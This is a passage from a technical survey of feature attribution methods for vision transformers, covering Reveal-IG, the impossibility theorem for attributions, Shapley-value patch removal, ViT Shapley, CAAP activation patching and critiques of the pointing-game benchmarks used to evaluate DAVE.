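The second term lets a pixel receive a nonzero score even if it has the reference colour. Suppose the output is $-z^2$, which is highest for a pixel of average colour, and the pixel has that colour, $x=0$. Integrated Gradients from zero gives it a score of 0. In Reveal-IG the expected output is $-(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. The mean stays at 0, but reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.25 raises the expected output from −1 to −0.0625, so the pixel gets a score of 0.94.

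#### The shadow experiment

To see how a path can distort scores, Murphy and Shrestha used functions of two inputs. They placed a small bump in the output near the origin, moved it in a circle around the origin, and recorded the scores at the fixed point $(1,1)$. Although the bump never came close to that point, the Integrated Gradients scores there still changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the origin to $(1,1)$. A map of the scores for all points showed that the bump affected everything far behind it, as seen from the origin.

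Completeness does not prevent this. If a path goes up one side of a bump in the model's output and down the other, it ends at the height where it began, so the sum of the two scores stays the same. But if the path passes slightly to one side of the peak, the output slopes sideways all along the bump, which adds to one score and subtracts from the other. Reveal-IG reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The reduction comes from its wide early distributions, which average the bump with everything around it.

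The methods also accumulated attribution at different stages of the path across 100 photographs. Integrated Gradients accumulated most of it early, when the path was still far from the photograph, while Expected Gradients accumulated it almost evenly and Reveal-IG mostly late. Reveal-IG's map therefore depends less on how the model responds to near-blank images, which is rarely of interest.

#### Results on ViT-B/16

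Murphy and Shrestha compared eight methods, including three variants of Integrated Gradients (IG), on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided IG builds its path step by step, changing the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) concentrates on the part of the path where the logit changes fastest. Blur-IG starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it.

The first two columns of the table show the insertion score minus the deletion score. One ranks pixels by their positive attribution scores only, and the other by absolute value. Sensitivity-n is the correlation between the summed attribution scores of a random set of pixels and the change in the logit when those pixels are removed. Higher is better in every column.

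| Method | Positive evidence | Absolute value | Share inside object | Sensitivity-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 0.053 | 0.326 | 0.528 | −0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.471 | 0.023 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.444 | 0.014 |
| Guided IG | 0.243 | 0.225 | 0.514 | 0.034 |
| IDG | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.536 | 0.025 |
| Blur-IG | 0.269 | 0.366 | 0.524 | 0.011 |
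| Reveal-IG | 0.495 | 0.377 | 0.555 | 0.081 |

Reveal-IG clearly leads in the first and last columns, which depend on the signs of the scores. Its lead in the middle two is within the margins of error. So it seems mainly better at distinguishing evidence for the class from evidence against it. A correlation of 0.081 is still tiny, and corresponds to less than 1% of the variance in the logit changes.

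Expected Gradients performed slightly worse than Integrated Gradients on all four measures. This counts against the idea that references drawn from the data are inherently better, but some of the gap may be sampling noise, because the test used only 50 random samples from a pool of 100 photographs.

Reveal-IG used 500 gradient evaluations per image, ten times as many as Integrated Gradients, and the comparison included no version of Integrated Gradients that also averaged over noise. On ResNet-50, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 on positive evidence and Integrated Gradients scored 0.076, but Reveal-IG fell to 0.124 when its path ended with almost no noise ($\sigma=1/256$). About 70% of its advantage therefore depended on leaving noise on the final image. Following a path of distributions does help, but much of the improvement may come from the same smoothing that SmoothGrad and DAVE use.

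Murphy and Shrestha did not evaluate DAVE, relevance propagation or attention methods, so it is unknown how Reveal-IG compares with them on a transformer.

#### Independent pixels and a noisy endpoint

The starting distribution matches each pixel's distribution in photographs but treats the pixels as independent, so its samples look like coloured static. This also affects the scores. Suppose the output is $z_1z_2$ and the two pixels are always equal in the data, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected output is 1 over real data but 0 over independent pixels. Reveal-IG would then start from the wrong average and credit the pixels with a rise that comes partly from treating them as independent. Murphy and Shrestha name the missing correlations as a limitation.

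DAVE's noisy copies are closely related to these distributions, since they range from the original photograph to a point halfway to pure noise. Reveal-IG's path covers nearly the whole range from photograph to pure noise, so many images on it resemble nothing in the training set.

The scores sum to

$$\sum_i a_i=\mathbb E_{\text{end}}[f(z)]-\mathbb E_{\text{start}}[f(z)],$$

and the first term is the expected logit under the remaining noise. If the model gives a photograph a logit of 8 but averages 7 on its noisy copies, the map accounts for the 7. Ending the path nearer the photograph would close this gap, at the price of the worse scores found on ResNet-50.

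The computation on that network takes about 1.1 seconds per image, roughly seven times as long as Integrated Gradients with the same 50 steps (165 milliseconds).

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing for questions such as whether more of a feature would raise the output. People often read a positive score as a yes to that question. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and Shapley values are all complete and linear.

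One feature is enough to see why. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(t)=t,\qquad g(t)=\min(2t,\;3-2t).$$

Both functions are 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But if the feature rises to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ drops to 0.8. The same argument applies to models that add up many such functions, because linearity lets us treat each function separately.

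Imagine a test that reads the scores and answers whether raising the feature would raise the output. Its sensitivity is the probability of a correct "yes", and its specificity the probability of a correct "no", each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le1 .$$

If the test returns "yes" with probability 0.7 for a score of 1, it does so for both $f$ and $g$, and is correct for $g$ only 30% of the time. Flipping a biased coin, without using the map, would be equally accurate.

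The proof assumes that the model class contains pairs like $f$ and $g$, which agree at the points being compared but behave differently near the input. Neural networks easily satisfy this. It also assumes that the references do not all lie within the small region that the question is about. Drawing many references does not help, since one can choose $g$ to have the same average as $f$ over them. Reveal-IG is complete only for the expected output, so the theorem does not apply to it as stated, but two one-feature functions with equal expected outputs at both ends of its path would still get the same score.

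The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the attributions of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish that trained image models behave like $g$. In their own image experiments, however, Bilodeau and colleagues found that all the methods performed close to chance.

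Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on altered inputs. Here, evaluating $f$ and $g$ at 1.1 answers the question. The plain gradient would also have worked, because it is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. The gradient does not satisfy completeness, and Bilodeau and colleagues identify a case in which it succeeds.

### Replies to the theorem

One response is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the usual axioms too restrictive. They show that a method which is complete, linear and gives nothing to unused inputs must, for nearly linear models, come close to the gradient multiplied by $x-x'$. They keep only linearity. Starting from scores for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, they build up scores for any continuous model. With two inputs between 0 and 1,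 one version gives

$$\phi(x)=\left(\int_0^1f(x_1,y)\,dy,\;\int_0^1f(y,x_2)\,dy\right),$$

so each input gets the average output with the other input left open. For the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, the second input then has a score of ½, although the model never uses it. The construction does not answer the earlier question either. With a single feature, the score is just the output, which is 1 for both $f$ and $g$.

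The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more practical defence, arguing that an imperfect method is worth using if it does more good than harm. It notes that Shapley values plotted over many data points reproduce the curves of an additive model. Such a plot would distinguish $f$ from $g$, but it requires evaluating the model at many inputs, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, whereas an attribution map for one photograph provides a single point on the plot.

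Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, attribute the problem to the complexity of the model. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that the prediction alone would have allowed. In a version from November 2026, they prove that even the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function's slope can always be changed in a tiny region around the input without changing its values on any finite set of other points. Explaining several inputs does not help, for the same reason.

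Gradients become informative once there is a known limit on how fast they can change. If the slope at the input is 1 and can change by at most 2 per unit, the output must keep rising as the feature grows by 0.5, for a total rise of at least 0.25. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying such a limit with the explanation. They still consider explanations without one useful for exploring data and finding bugs.

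Their proofs cover tabular data, and they leave images to future work. If the idea carries over to images, it justifies averaging over noise better than cleaner-looking maps do. When a model's output is bounded, averaging it over Gaussian noise added to the input gives a smoothed model whose gradient can't change arbitrarily fast. SmoothGrad's map would then support conclusions about the smoothed model, though not about the original. DAVE's averaged weights are generally not the gradient of any function, so this argument doesn't extend to them.

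## Removing image regions without leaving the data distribution

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running a model on altered images. A family of attribution methods also does this, hiding parts of an image and crediting each part with the resulting change in the output. These methods have to replace the hidden parts with something, and the choice of replacement can completely change the attribution map. Vision transformers offer an unusual alternative because they can process an image with some patches missing.

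### Shapley values

The simplest removal method, hiding one patch at a time, fails when patches are redundant. Suppose a "dog" logit depends on three patches, which show a snout, an ear and some grass. The snout or the ear is enough for a logit of 6, and having both adds nothing. Grass adds 3 if at least one of them is visible, but gives 0 by itself. The full image has a logit of 9. Hiding only the snout or only the ear leaves the logit at 9, while hiding the grass lowers it to 6. The snout and ear therefore each score 0 and the grass scores 3, as if the grass were the only evidence for a dog.

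Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by revealing the patches one at a time in every possible order. A patch's score is its average contribution at the moment it appears:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $d$ is the number of patches, $S$ is the set revealed before patch $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only $S$ is visible.

| Order | Snout | Ear | Grass |
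| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| snout, ear, grass | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| snout, grass, ear | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| ear, snout, grass | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| ear, grass, snout | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| grass, snout, ear | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| grass, ear, snout | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The scores sum to 9, interchangeable patches get equal scores, and a patch that never changes the output gets zero. Computing the scores exactly is infeasible for a ViT-B/16, which has 196 patches and therefore about $10^{59}$ subsets, so in practice they have to be estimated from samples.

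### What replaces a missing patch

An ordinary classifier has no output for part of an image, so an attribution method has to define $v(S)$, the output when only the patches in $S$ are visible. It can fill the hidden patches with a constant colour, content from randomly drawn images (marginal removal) or content that fits the visible patches (conditional removal).

Take two pixels that always match in the data and are both black (0) or both white (1) with equal probability. The model outputs the value of the first pixel and never reads the second. For an image in which both are white, the options give:

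| Hidden pixels become | Output, none visible | Only first visible | Only second visible | Score of first | Score of second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A marginal draw | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| A conditional draw | ½ | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

Under conditional removal, seeing the second pixel reveals the first, so the unused pixel gets half of the credit.

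### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls marginal values true to the model and conditional values true to the data. Being true to the model matters most clearly when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose every horse photograph in a dataset carries a watermark, and the classifier uses only the watermark. Conditional values would split the credit between the watermark and the horse, partly hiding the fault an auditor is looking for. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost all uses, because conditional values confuse association with causation.

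The argument for conditional removal is that marginal removal runs the model on inputs that never occur. For example, the model $x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$ gives the same output as the model above on every image in the data, always 0 or 1, but its marginal scores for the white image are 5.5 and −5. Those scores come entirely from mismatched pixels. The conditional scores are still ¼ and ¼. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management for this reason, according to Sarpong and Commey.

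Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. In one experiment, loan applicants could set up to ten of their features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring. Following the marginal values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional ones. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, is exactly how much the model's output falls when that feature is set to its average. A real applicant who earned more would probably change in other ways too, though.

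Another experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes. Conditional values also gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include it. That would be an error in a description of the model, but it could help expose a model that uses proxies for a sensitive feature.

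*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a compromise that uses known causal relations between features to separate direct from indirect effects, but nobody knows these relations for the patches of a photograph.

Attributions that are true to the model rather than to the data seem better for finding out what an image classifier relies on, but only to the extent that the model's output on the filled image is meaningful. Marginal removal turns a photograph into a collage, and the model may be responding to the seams. Conditional removal avoids this but requires expectations that are hard to estimate, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also notes. An image generator can supply plausible fillings, and some evaluations of attribution maps use one.

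### DFAX

Li and Ting (2026), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, published at the AAAI conference, take the side of the data further than conditional Shapley values do. They define a valid attribution as one that the data distribution supports, and they rule out building it from any synthetic input. Their method, DFAX, takes the classifier's predictions on an unmodified dataset and scores feature $s$ of an input $x^*$ by

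$$I(x^*,s)=p^s(x^*\mid\text{predicted class})-p^s(x^*\mid\text{all other classes}),$$

where $p^s$ is the estimated density of that feature's value. A pixel scores high if its value is common among images with the same prediction and rare among the rest.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets. Eight contain tables or text, and the other two are MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which consist of 28×28 greyscale images of digits and clothing. None of the classifiers was a vision transformer. DFAX had an average deletion score of 0.324 (lower is better), against 0.460 for the next best method. Its lead was large on MNIST (0.161 against 0.459) but small on Fashion-MNIST (0.230 against 0.257). It was also the fastest method they compared, because it does not query the classifier again.

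DFAX is fast, but it can't tell which of two matching pixels the model uses, and it considers each feature alone. If the class depends on whether two random pixels match, each pixel is equally likely to be black in either class, so both score zero. MNIST digits are centered, so a pixel at a fixed position helps predict the class. In ordinary photographs the object can be anywhere, and DFAX would probably do much worse.

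The evaluation also breaks the definition's rule. Li and Ting computed the deletion scores by replacing features with random noise, which produces the kind of input they exclude from explanations. They reply that the rule applies to building an explanation, not to testing one. That is consistent, but the distribution shift then affects the scores instead of the maps.

### Dropping tokens

A vision transformer's layers accept any number of tokens, so one can delete the tokens of the hidden patches instead of filling those patches with substitute pixels. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, and the softmax divides the attention among them. If three tokens had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, dropping the last changes the others to 0.625 and 0.375.

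Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared dropping tokens with painting patches black. Using 10,000 ImageNet validation images, they blackened patches for a ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for a ViT-S of similar size. With half of the patches black, the ResNet's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes that fit a picture full of black squares, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes, and when they changed, the new label was usually related to the old one.

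Jain and colleagues call the distortion missingness bias, and they found that it made LIME, a common attribution method, unreliable on the ResNet. LIME hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. The ResNet's LIME maps made with different fill colours agreed little more than random maps did. Removing the top-scoring patches changed the ResNet's predictions about equally fast whether the ranking came from its own LIME map, another model's map or chance. The transformer's predictions changed clearly fastest when the ranking came from its own map.

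The main comparison changes the architecture and the removal method together, so it doesn't show how much dropping tokens contributes. Jain and colleagues also retrained both models with half the patches missing. This repaired the ResNet but changed little for the transformer, so they concluded that transformers need no retraining.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise overstates the case by describing token dropping as free of missingness bias. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) hid random patches from ViT-Base models in several ways and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the full image. Most methods kept the probabilities close when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, the probabilities drifted under every method, including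 attention masking, which has the same effect as dropping tokens, unless the model had been fine-tuned on partial images. After fine-tuning, attention masking and painting patches black worked about equally well. Training on partial images therefore matters more than how the patches are removed. The two studies are compatible, since a model can keep its top label while its probabilities change a good deal.

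Correcting the model's outputs takes less compute and may be enough in some cases. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a ViT-B/16 that often switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blackened irrelevant parts of a brain scan, although the tumor was still visible. Without changing the model, they trained a linear correction, $Wz+b$, of its logits $z$ to recover its predictions for the complete images. This often reduced the missingness bias more than retraining or attention masking did.

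Sridhar and colleagues measure bias by comparing only how often the model predicts each class, so a useless correction that guessed "tumor" at the right rate would score perfectly. They also report better accuracy on incomplete images, which suggests that the logits still contained usable evidence. They warn that the correction may overfit with 1,000 classes, because $W$ would have a million entries.

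### ViT Shapley

To compute Shapley values, Covert and colleagues fine-tune a copy $g$ of the classifier $f$ to reproduce the full-image prediction from a random subset of patches. The loss is lowest when $g$ outputs the expected value of $f$ given the visible patches. For example, if the visible patches fit two equally common photographs, to which $f$ gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the best output is 0.7. The copy thus learns conditional removal without generating any pixels. It also has the weakness of conditional values. If a horse always appears with a watermark, $g$ can learn to recognize either one, even if $f$ uses only the watermark.

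The remaining problem is cost. KernelSHAP, a standard estimator that fits an additive model to the outputs for sampled subsets, needed more than 100,000 model evaluations per image to converge. Covert and colleagues instead train a second transformer, the explainer, to predict all 196 scores in one pass. The training loss is

$$\mathbb E_S\left[\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\right],$$

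with the constraint that the scores sum to $v(\text{all})-v(\varnothing)$. Subset sizes get particular weights, under which the exact Shapley values minimize the loss. In the three-patch example, the snout and the grass together give an output of 9 but have scores that sum to 5.5. No other scores that sum to 9 come closer over all the subsets combined. Training therefore needs no correct Shapley values as labels. The explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 evaluations.

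Covert and colleagues tested it on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and on the MURA X-rays. RISE, one of the methods in the table, averages the model's outputs over many random masks. The last column covers maps for classes other than the correct one. If such a map is good, the probability of its class should rise as patches are restored.

| Method | Deletion, ImageNette (lower is better) | Deletion, MURA (lower is better) | Insertion for other classes, ImageNette (higher is better) |
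| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 | 0.093 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf (first method) | 0.779 | 0.551 | 0.004 |
| Plain gradient | 0.808 | 0.537 | 0.006 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 | 0.023 |
| Rollout | 0.880 | 0.692 | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.942 | 0.813 | 0.006 |
| Random scores | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.005 |

The tests favour ViT Shapley by design because they remove patches and use the same fine-tuned classifier that supplied $v(S)$. Covert and colleagues therefore repeated the removal test with a separately trained model, and ViT Shapley still came first. Its lead in faithfulness correlation for the correct class was negligible on ImageNette (0.711 against 0.705).

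Later work also trains an explainer. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) builds on the two training stages of ViT Shapley. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains the explainer directly on rough Shapley estimates. This can work because errors that average to zero cancel in a squared loss. For example, if the estimates for a patch are 1 and 3, the best prediction is 2. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) computes Shapley values for models that answer questions about images, dividing the credit between the question's words and the visual tokens.

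### CAAP

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, intervene inside the network instead of changing the pixels. Their method, CAAP, runs the model once on the photograph and once on a plain white image. For each patch, it copies the photograph's activations for that patch and its eight neighbours into the run on the white image. It does this in the first two thirds of the layers (16 of 24 in a ViT-L), then lets the class token continue to the output. The patch's score is the resulting class score.

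The copied activations already contain information from other parts of the photograph. Izadi and colleagues want this context because a classifier can infer little from a scrap of fur on a white background. They stop before the last third of the layers because an object's tokens attend more to the background there. In their ablations, faithfulness peaked at intermediate depths, and copying a single patch without its neighbours gave the worst results.

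The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, and the pointing score, which is the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The pointing scores are consistent with a sample of 128 images rather than the 500 that the paper mentions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Model | Insertion minus deletion, CAAP | Best other method | Pointing, CAAP | Best other method |
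| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 74.2% | 56.3% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 82.8% | 70.3% |

On DeiT3-L, a multi-layer version of Input×Gradient with LibraGrad's corrections did better on the first measure. On ViT-L, pasting the pixels themselves into a white image did worse than CAAP, with a deletion score of 55.6 against 42.7, so the internal context helps.

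It also makes the scores harder to interpret. A high score means the activations at a position support the class, but the pixels there may not. If the model uses the token for a patch of sky to store information about the whole picture, CAAP could mark the sky as evidence for a dog. The weak pointing score on DINOv2-L would fit this, although all the other methods also did poorly on that model. CAAP also inserts one small region at a time, so it can miss evidence that matters only in combination with other regions, like the grass in the three-patch example. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully model such interactions.

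CAAP does not escape distribution shift either. Each copied activation comes from a real photograph, but the class token attends to nine tokens from the photograph and the rest from a blank white image, a mixture that no input produces. Izadi and colleagues concede that changing internal representations creates out-of-distribution patterns, and suggest that transformers tolerate them better than convolutional networks do. Faithfulness hardly changed when they replaced the white image with a black, grey or noisy one, which is some evidence that the choice of background matters little.

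*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) gives a geometric reason why such mixtures leave the distribution. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are on its edge, but combining one coordinate from each can give $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc. This departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs and that happens to produce the expected answer.

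Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for misleading interventions in language models. They first planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all normal prompts. The distance between an altered state and the nearest natural ones poorly predicted which interventions used a planted pathway, so checking that activations look normal would not be enough to detect them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range, compared with about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B for one type of intervention on a grammar task.

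The 30% figure comes from interventions trained to produce a particular answer, and Liu and Chen found that such training steers interventions toward hidden pathways. CAAP only copies activations, so its risk is probably smaller. But Liu and Chen's check can miss unnatural combinations of individually normal values, the kind CAAP creates. The CAAP experiments also include no comparable check on a vision transformer.

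## Localization tests

Localization tests are a common way to compare attribution methods. They check whether a method's scores fall on the object named by the class. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) states the assumption behind these tests, which is that a map for a label should highlight the region inside a human-drawn box around the labelled object. Most of DAVE's numerical evidence comes from two such tests, the Grid Pointing Game and the Energy Pointing Game.

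### The pointing games

Zhang and colleagues introduced the original pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, according to *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). The result can depend heavily on the form of the map. KernelSHAP, for example, often gives the same score to every pixel in a region, so hundreds of pixels tie for the maximum. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP led the pointing game on ViT-B/16 with 0.961 when a hit required only one pixel of the top region to lie inside the object. When the researchers instead drew a pixel at random from that region, KernelSHAP fell behind the averaged Routing Game.

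Later versions use the whole map. For the grid version, researchers join four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 image and compute a separate map for each class. Let $A(p)$ be the score of pixel $p$ and $A^+(p)=\max(A(p),0)$ its positive part. The score for the class in cell $i$ is

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{cell }i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p\in\text{grid}}A^+(p)}.$$

The energy version uses a single photograph and replaces the cell with the box around the labelled object:

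$$\text{EnergyPG}=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{box}}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p\in\text{image}}A^+(p)}.$$

Suppose a grid shows a terrier, an ambulance, a boat and a teapot, and the map is for the class "ambulance". The middle columns of the table give the percentage of positive scores in each cell.

| Map | Terrier | Ambulance | Boat | Teapot | Grid score | Cell with the brightest pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
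| Uniform | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25% | none |
| Diffuse, with a peak on the ambulance | 24 | 28 | 24 | 24 | 28% | ambulance |
| Concentrated, with a bright speck on the boat | 5 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 80% | boat |

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that a uniform map scores $1/n^2$ in a grid of $n\times n$ photographs. Any method that ignores the class, such as attention rollout, would get the same average. In a $2\times 2$ grid, its map is identical for all four classes, so its shares of the four cells sum to 100% and average 25%, however neatly the map outlines the objects. The energy score has no fixed baseline, because a uniform map scores whatever fraction of the photograph the box covers.

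In the main text of the DAVE preprint, Wróbel and colleagues say that the grid score measures whether the highest-scoring location falls inside the correct region, but their appendix gives the formula above. A test based on the highest-scoring location would pass the diffuse map in the table and fail the concentrated one. The published scores fit the formula better, because a hit rate over 500 grids with four maps each would normally be a multiple of 0.05%, and a score such as 60.19% is not.

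### DAVE's results

Wróbel and colleagues built their 500 grids from ImageNet validation photographs that the model classifies correctly and with high confidence. For the energy score they used the official ImageNet boxes, and combined the boxes when a photograph had several. They compared DAVE with six methods. These are the grid scores, in percent:

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
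| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input×Gradient | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 30.18 | 31.48 | 33.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 | 36.11 | 31.68 | 36.98 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 | 42.58 | 34.62 | 28.96 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 54.63 | 53.84 | 37.49 |
| Chefer and colleagues (first method) | 54.98 | 55.47 | 52.27 | 49.99 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |

DAVE scores highest on all four models, leading the best competitor by about 1.3 points on DINO, 1.8 on ViT-B, 8.1 on DeiT and 11.9 on DeiT-III. Wróbel and colleagues give no margins of error. If scores varied by 15 points from grid to grid, an average over 500 grids would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the two smaller leads might disappear if the test were repeated with other photographs.

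The energy scores, also in percent, are closer together:

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input×Gradient | 55.33 | 62.72 | 67.32 | 69.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 56.02 | 60.78 | 68.10 | 70.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 58.51 | 64.22 | 68.12 | 72.15 |
| LeGrad | 80.06 | 77.83 | 77.54 | 82.26 |
| AttnLRP | 60.75 | 68.16 | 77.65 | 75.98 |
| Chefer and colleagues (first method) | 80.82 | 79.62 | 81.94 | 81.56 |
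| DAVE | 78.60 | 82.23 | 82.43 | 83.38 |

On ViT-B, DAVE ranks third, behind both Chefer et al.'s method and LeGrad. On the other three models, it leads by 0.5 to 2.6 points.

The two tests sometimes disagree sharply about the same maps. On DINO, LeGrad puts 82% of its positive scores inside the box, but its grid score of 29% is below that of Input×Gradient. Its maps evidently highlight objects without distinguishing between classes. This may be because LeGrad applies the classifier to averaged tokens from every layer, whereas Wróbel and colleagues trained DINO's linear layer only on the final class token. AttnLRP shows the opposite pattern on ViT-B, where it is second in the grid test but barely ahead of Integrated Gradients in the energy test. Its scores seem to fall in the right photograph but spread over the object's surroundings.

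The energy test also has a mismatch between its maps, which explain the predicted class, and its boxes, which mark the labelled object. DeiT-B misclassifies about 18% of the ImageNet validation images, and for those the map and the box refer to different classes. Often they still refer to the same object, as when the model confuses two breeds of dog. The mismatch affects every method, so it probably reduces the measured differences between methods more than it favours any one of them.

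DAVE also beat the built-in explanations of both B-cos transformers in both tests, with grid scores of 84.00% and 88.43%. The ordinary gradient methods were far behind in the grid test, where the best of them, SmoothGrad, scored 60.27% and 61.30%. DAVE's gain is notable because in *B-cos Networks* the built-in explanations had the best grid scores of all the methods tried on those models, and no method explained a conventional network as well.

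DAVE matches or beats LeGrad and the method of Chefer and colleagues on most models, even though it explains the whole network down to the pixels and they stop at the patch tokens. This counts in DAVE's favour because Rao and colleagues found that much of the gap between methods comes from how far back through the network they go. In the grid test, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient localized poorly when applied at the pixels, but about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last layer of features, where Grad-CAM is also applied.

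### Missing comparisons

Comparing DAVE with the six competitors doesn't show which part of DAVE produces its lead. Input×Gradient with LibraGrad's corrections would be DAVE without the averaging, so its score would show how much the averaging adds. SmoothGrad with DAVE's rotations, shifts and flips would show how much discarding operator variation matters. Wróbel and colleagues show a version of DAVE that keeps operator variation, but only in pictures. Averaging AttnLRP over the same copies would also be informative, since AttnLRP used a single copy and still came within two points of DAVE on ViT-B.

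Expected Gradients and ViT Shapley are also absent. They represent the other two uses of a distribution, averaging over reference images and filling in removed regions. Without them, DAVE's results provide little evidence about whether averaging over altered copies is the best way to use a distribution.

Blurring the attribution maps is a control that takes less compute. Both pointing games discard negative scores before summing, which penalizes noisy maps. Suppose the positive and negative scores total +10 and −4 in the correct cell, and +8 and −8 in each of the other three. All the net evidence is in the correct cell, but the grid score is only $10/34$, or 29%. If a blur lets the positive and negative scores within each cell cancel, the grid score rises to 100%.

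Rao and colleagues observed this effect on VGG11, a convolutional network. They blurred Integrated Gradients maps with a 257-pixel-wide filter, on grids of 448×448 pixels, and the blurred maps localized better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Blurring also improved Input×Gradient on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suspect that batch normalization scrambles the signs of the contributions by centring each layer's inputs. LayerNorm also centres its inputs, so the effect of blurring on a vision transformer is hard to predict. The patch-level methods in DAVE's tables have a built-in advantage, because enlarging a 14×14 map makes it smooth.

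The Routing Game experiments on ViT-B/16 are less favourable to DAVE. No existing method, including DAVE, put a larger share of relevance inside the object than AttnLRP (0.644). In the DAVE paper's energy test on ViT-B, DAVE beat AttnLRP by 18 points. The two studies used different trained weights, and one used object outlines while the other used boxes. AttnLRP's tuned settings may also matter, since Wróbel and colleagues generally ran competing methods with default settings. DAVE's lead over AttnLRP on the energy score therefore seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

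### Evidence outside the box

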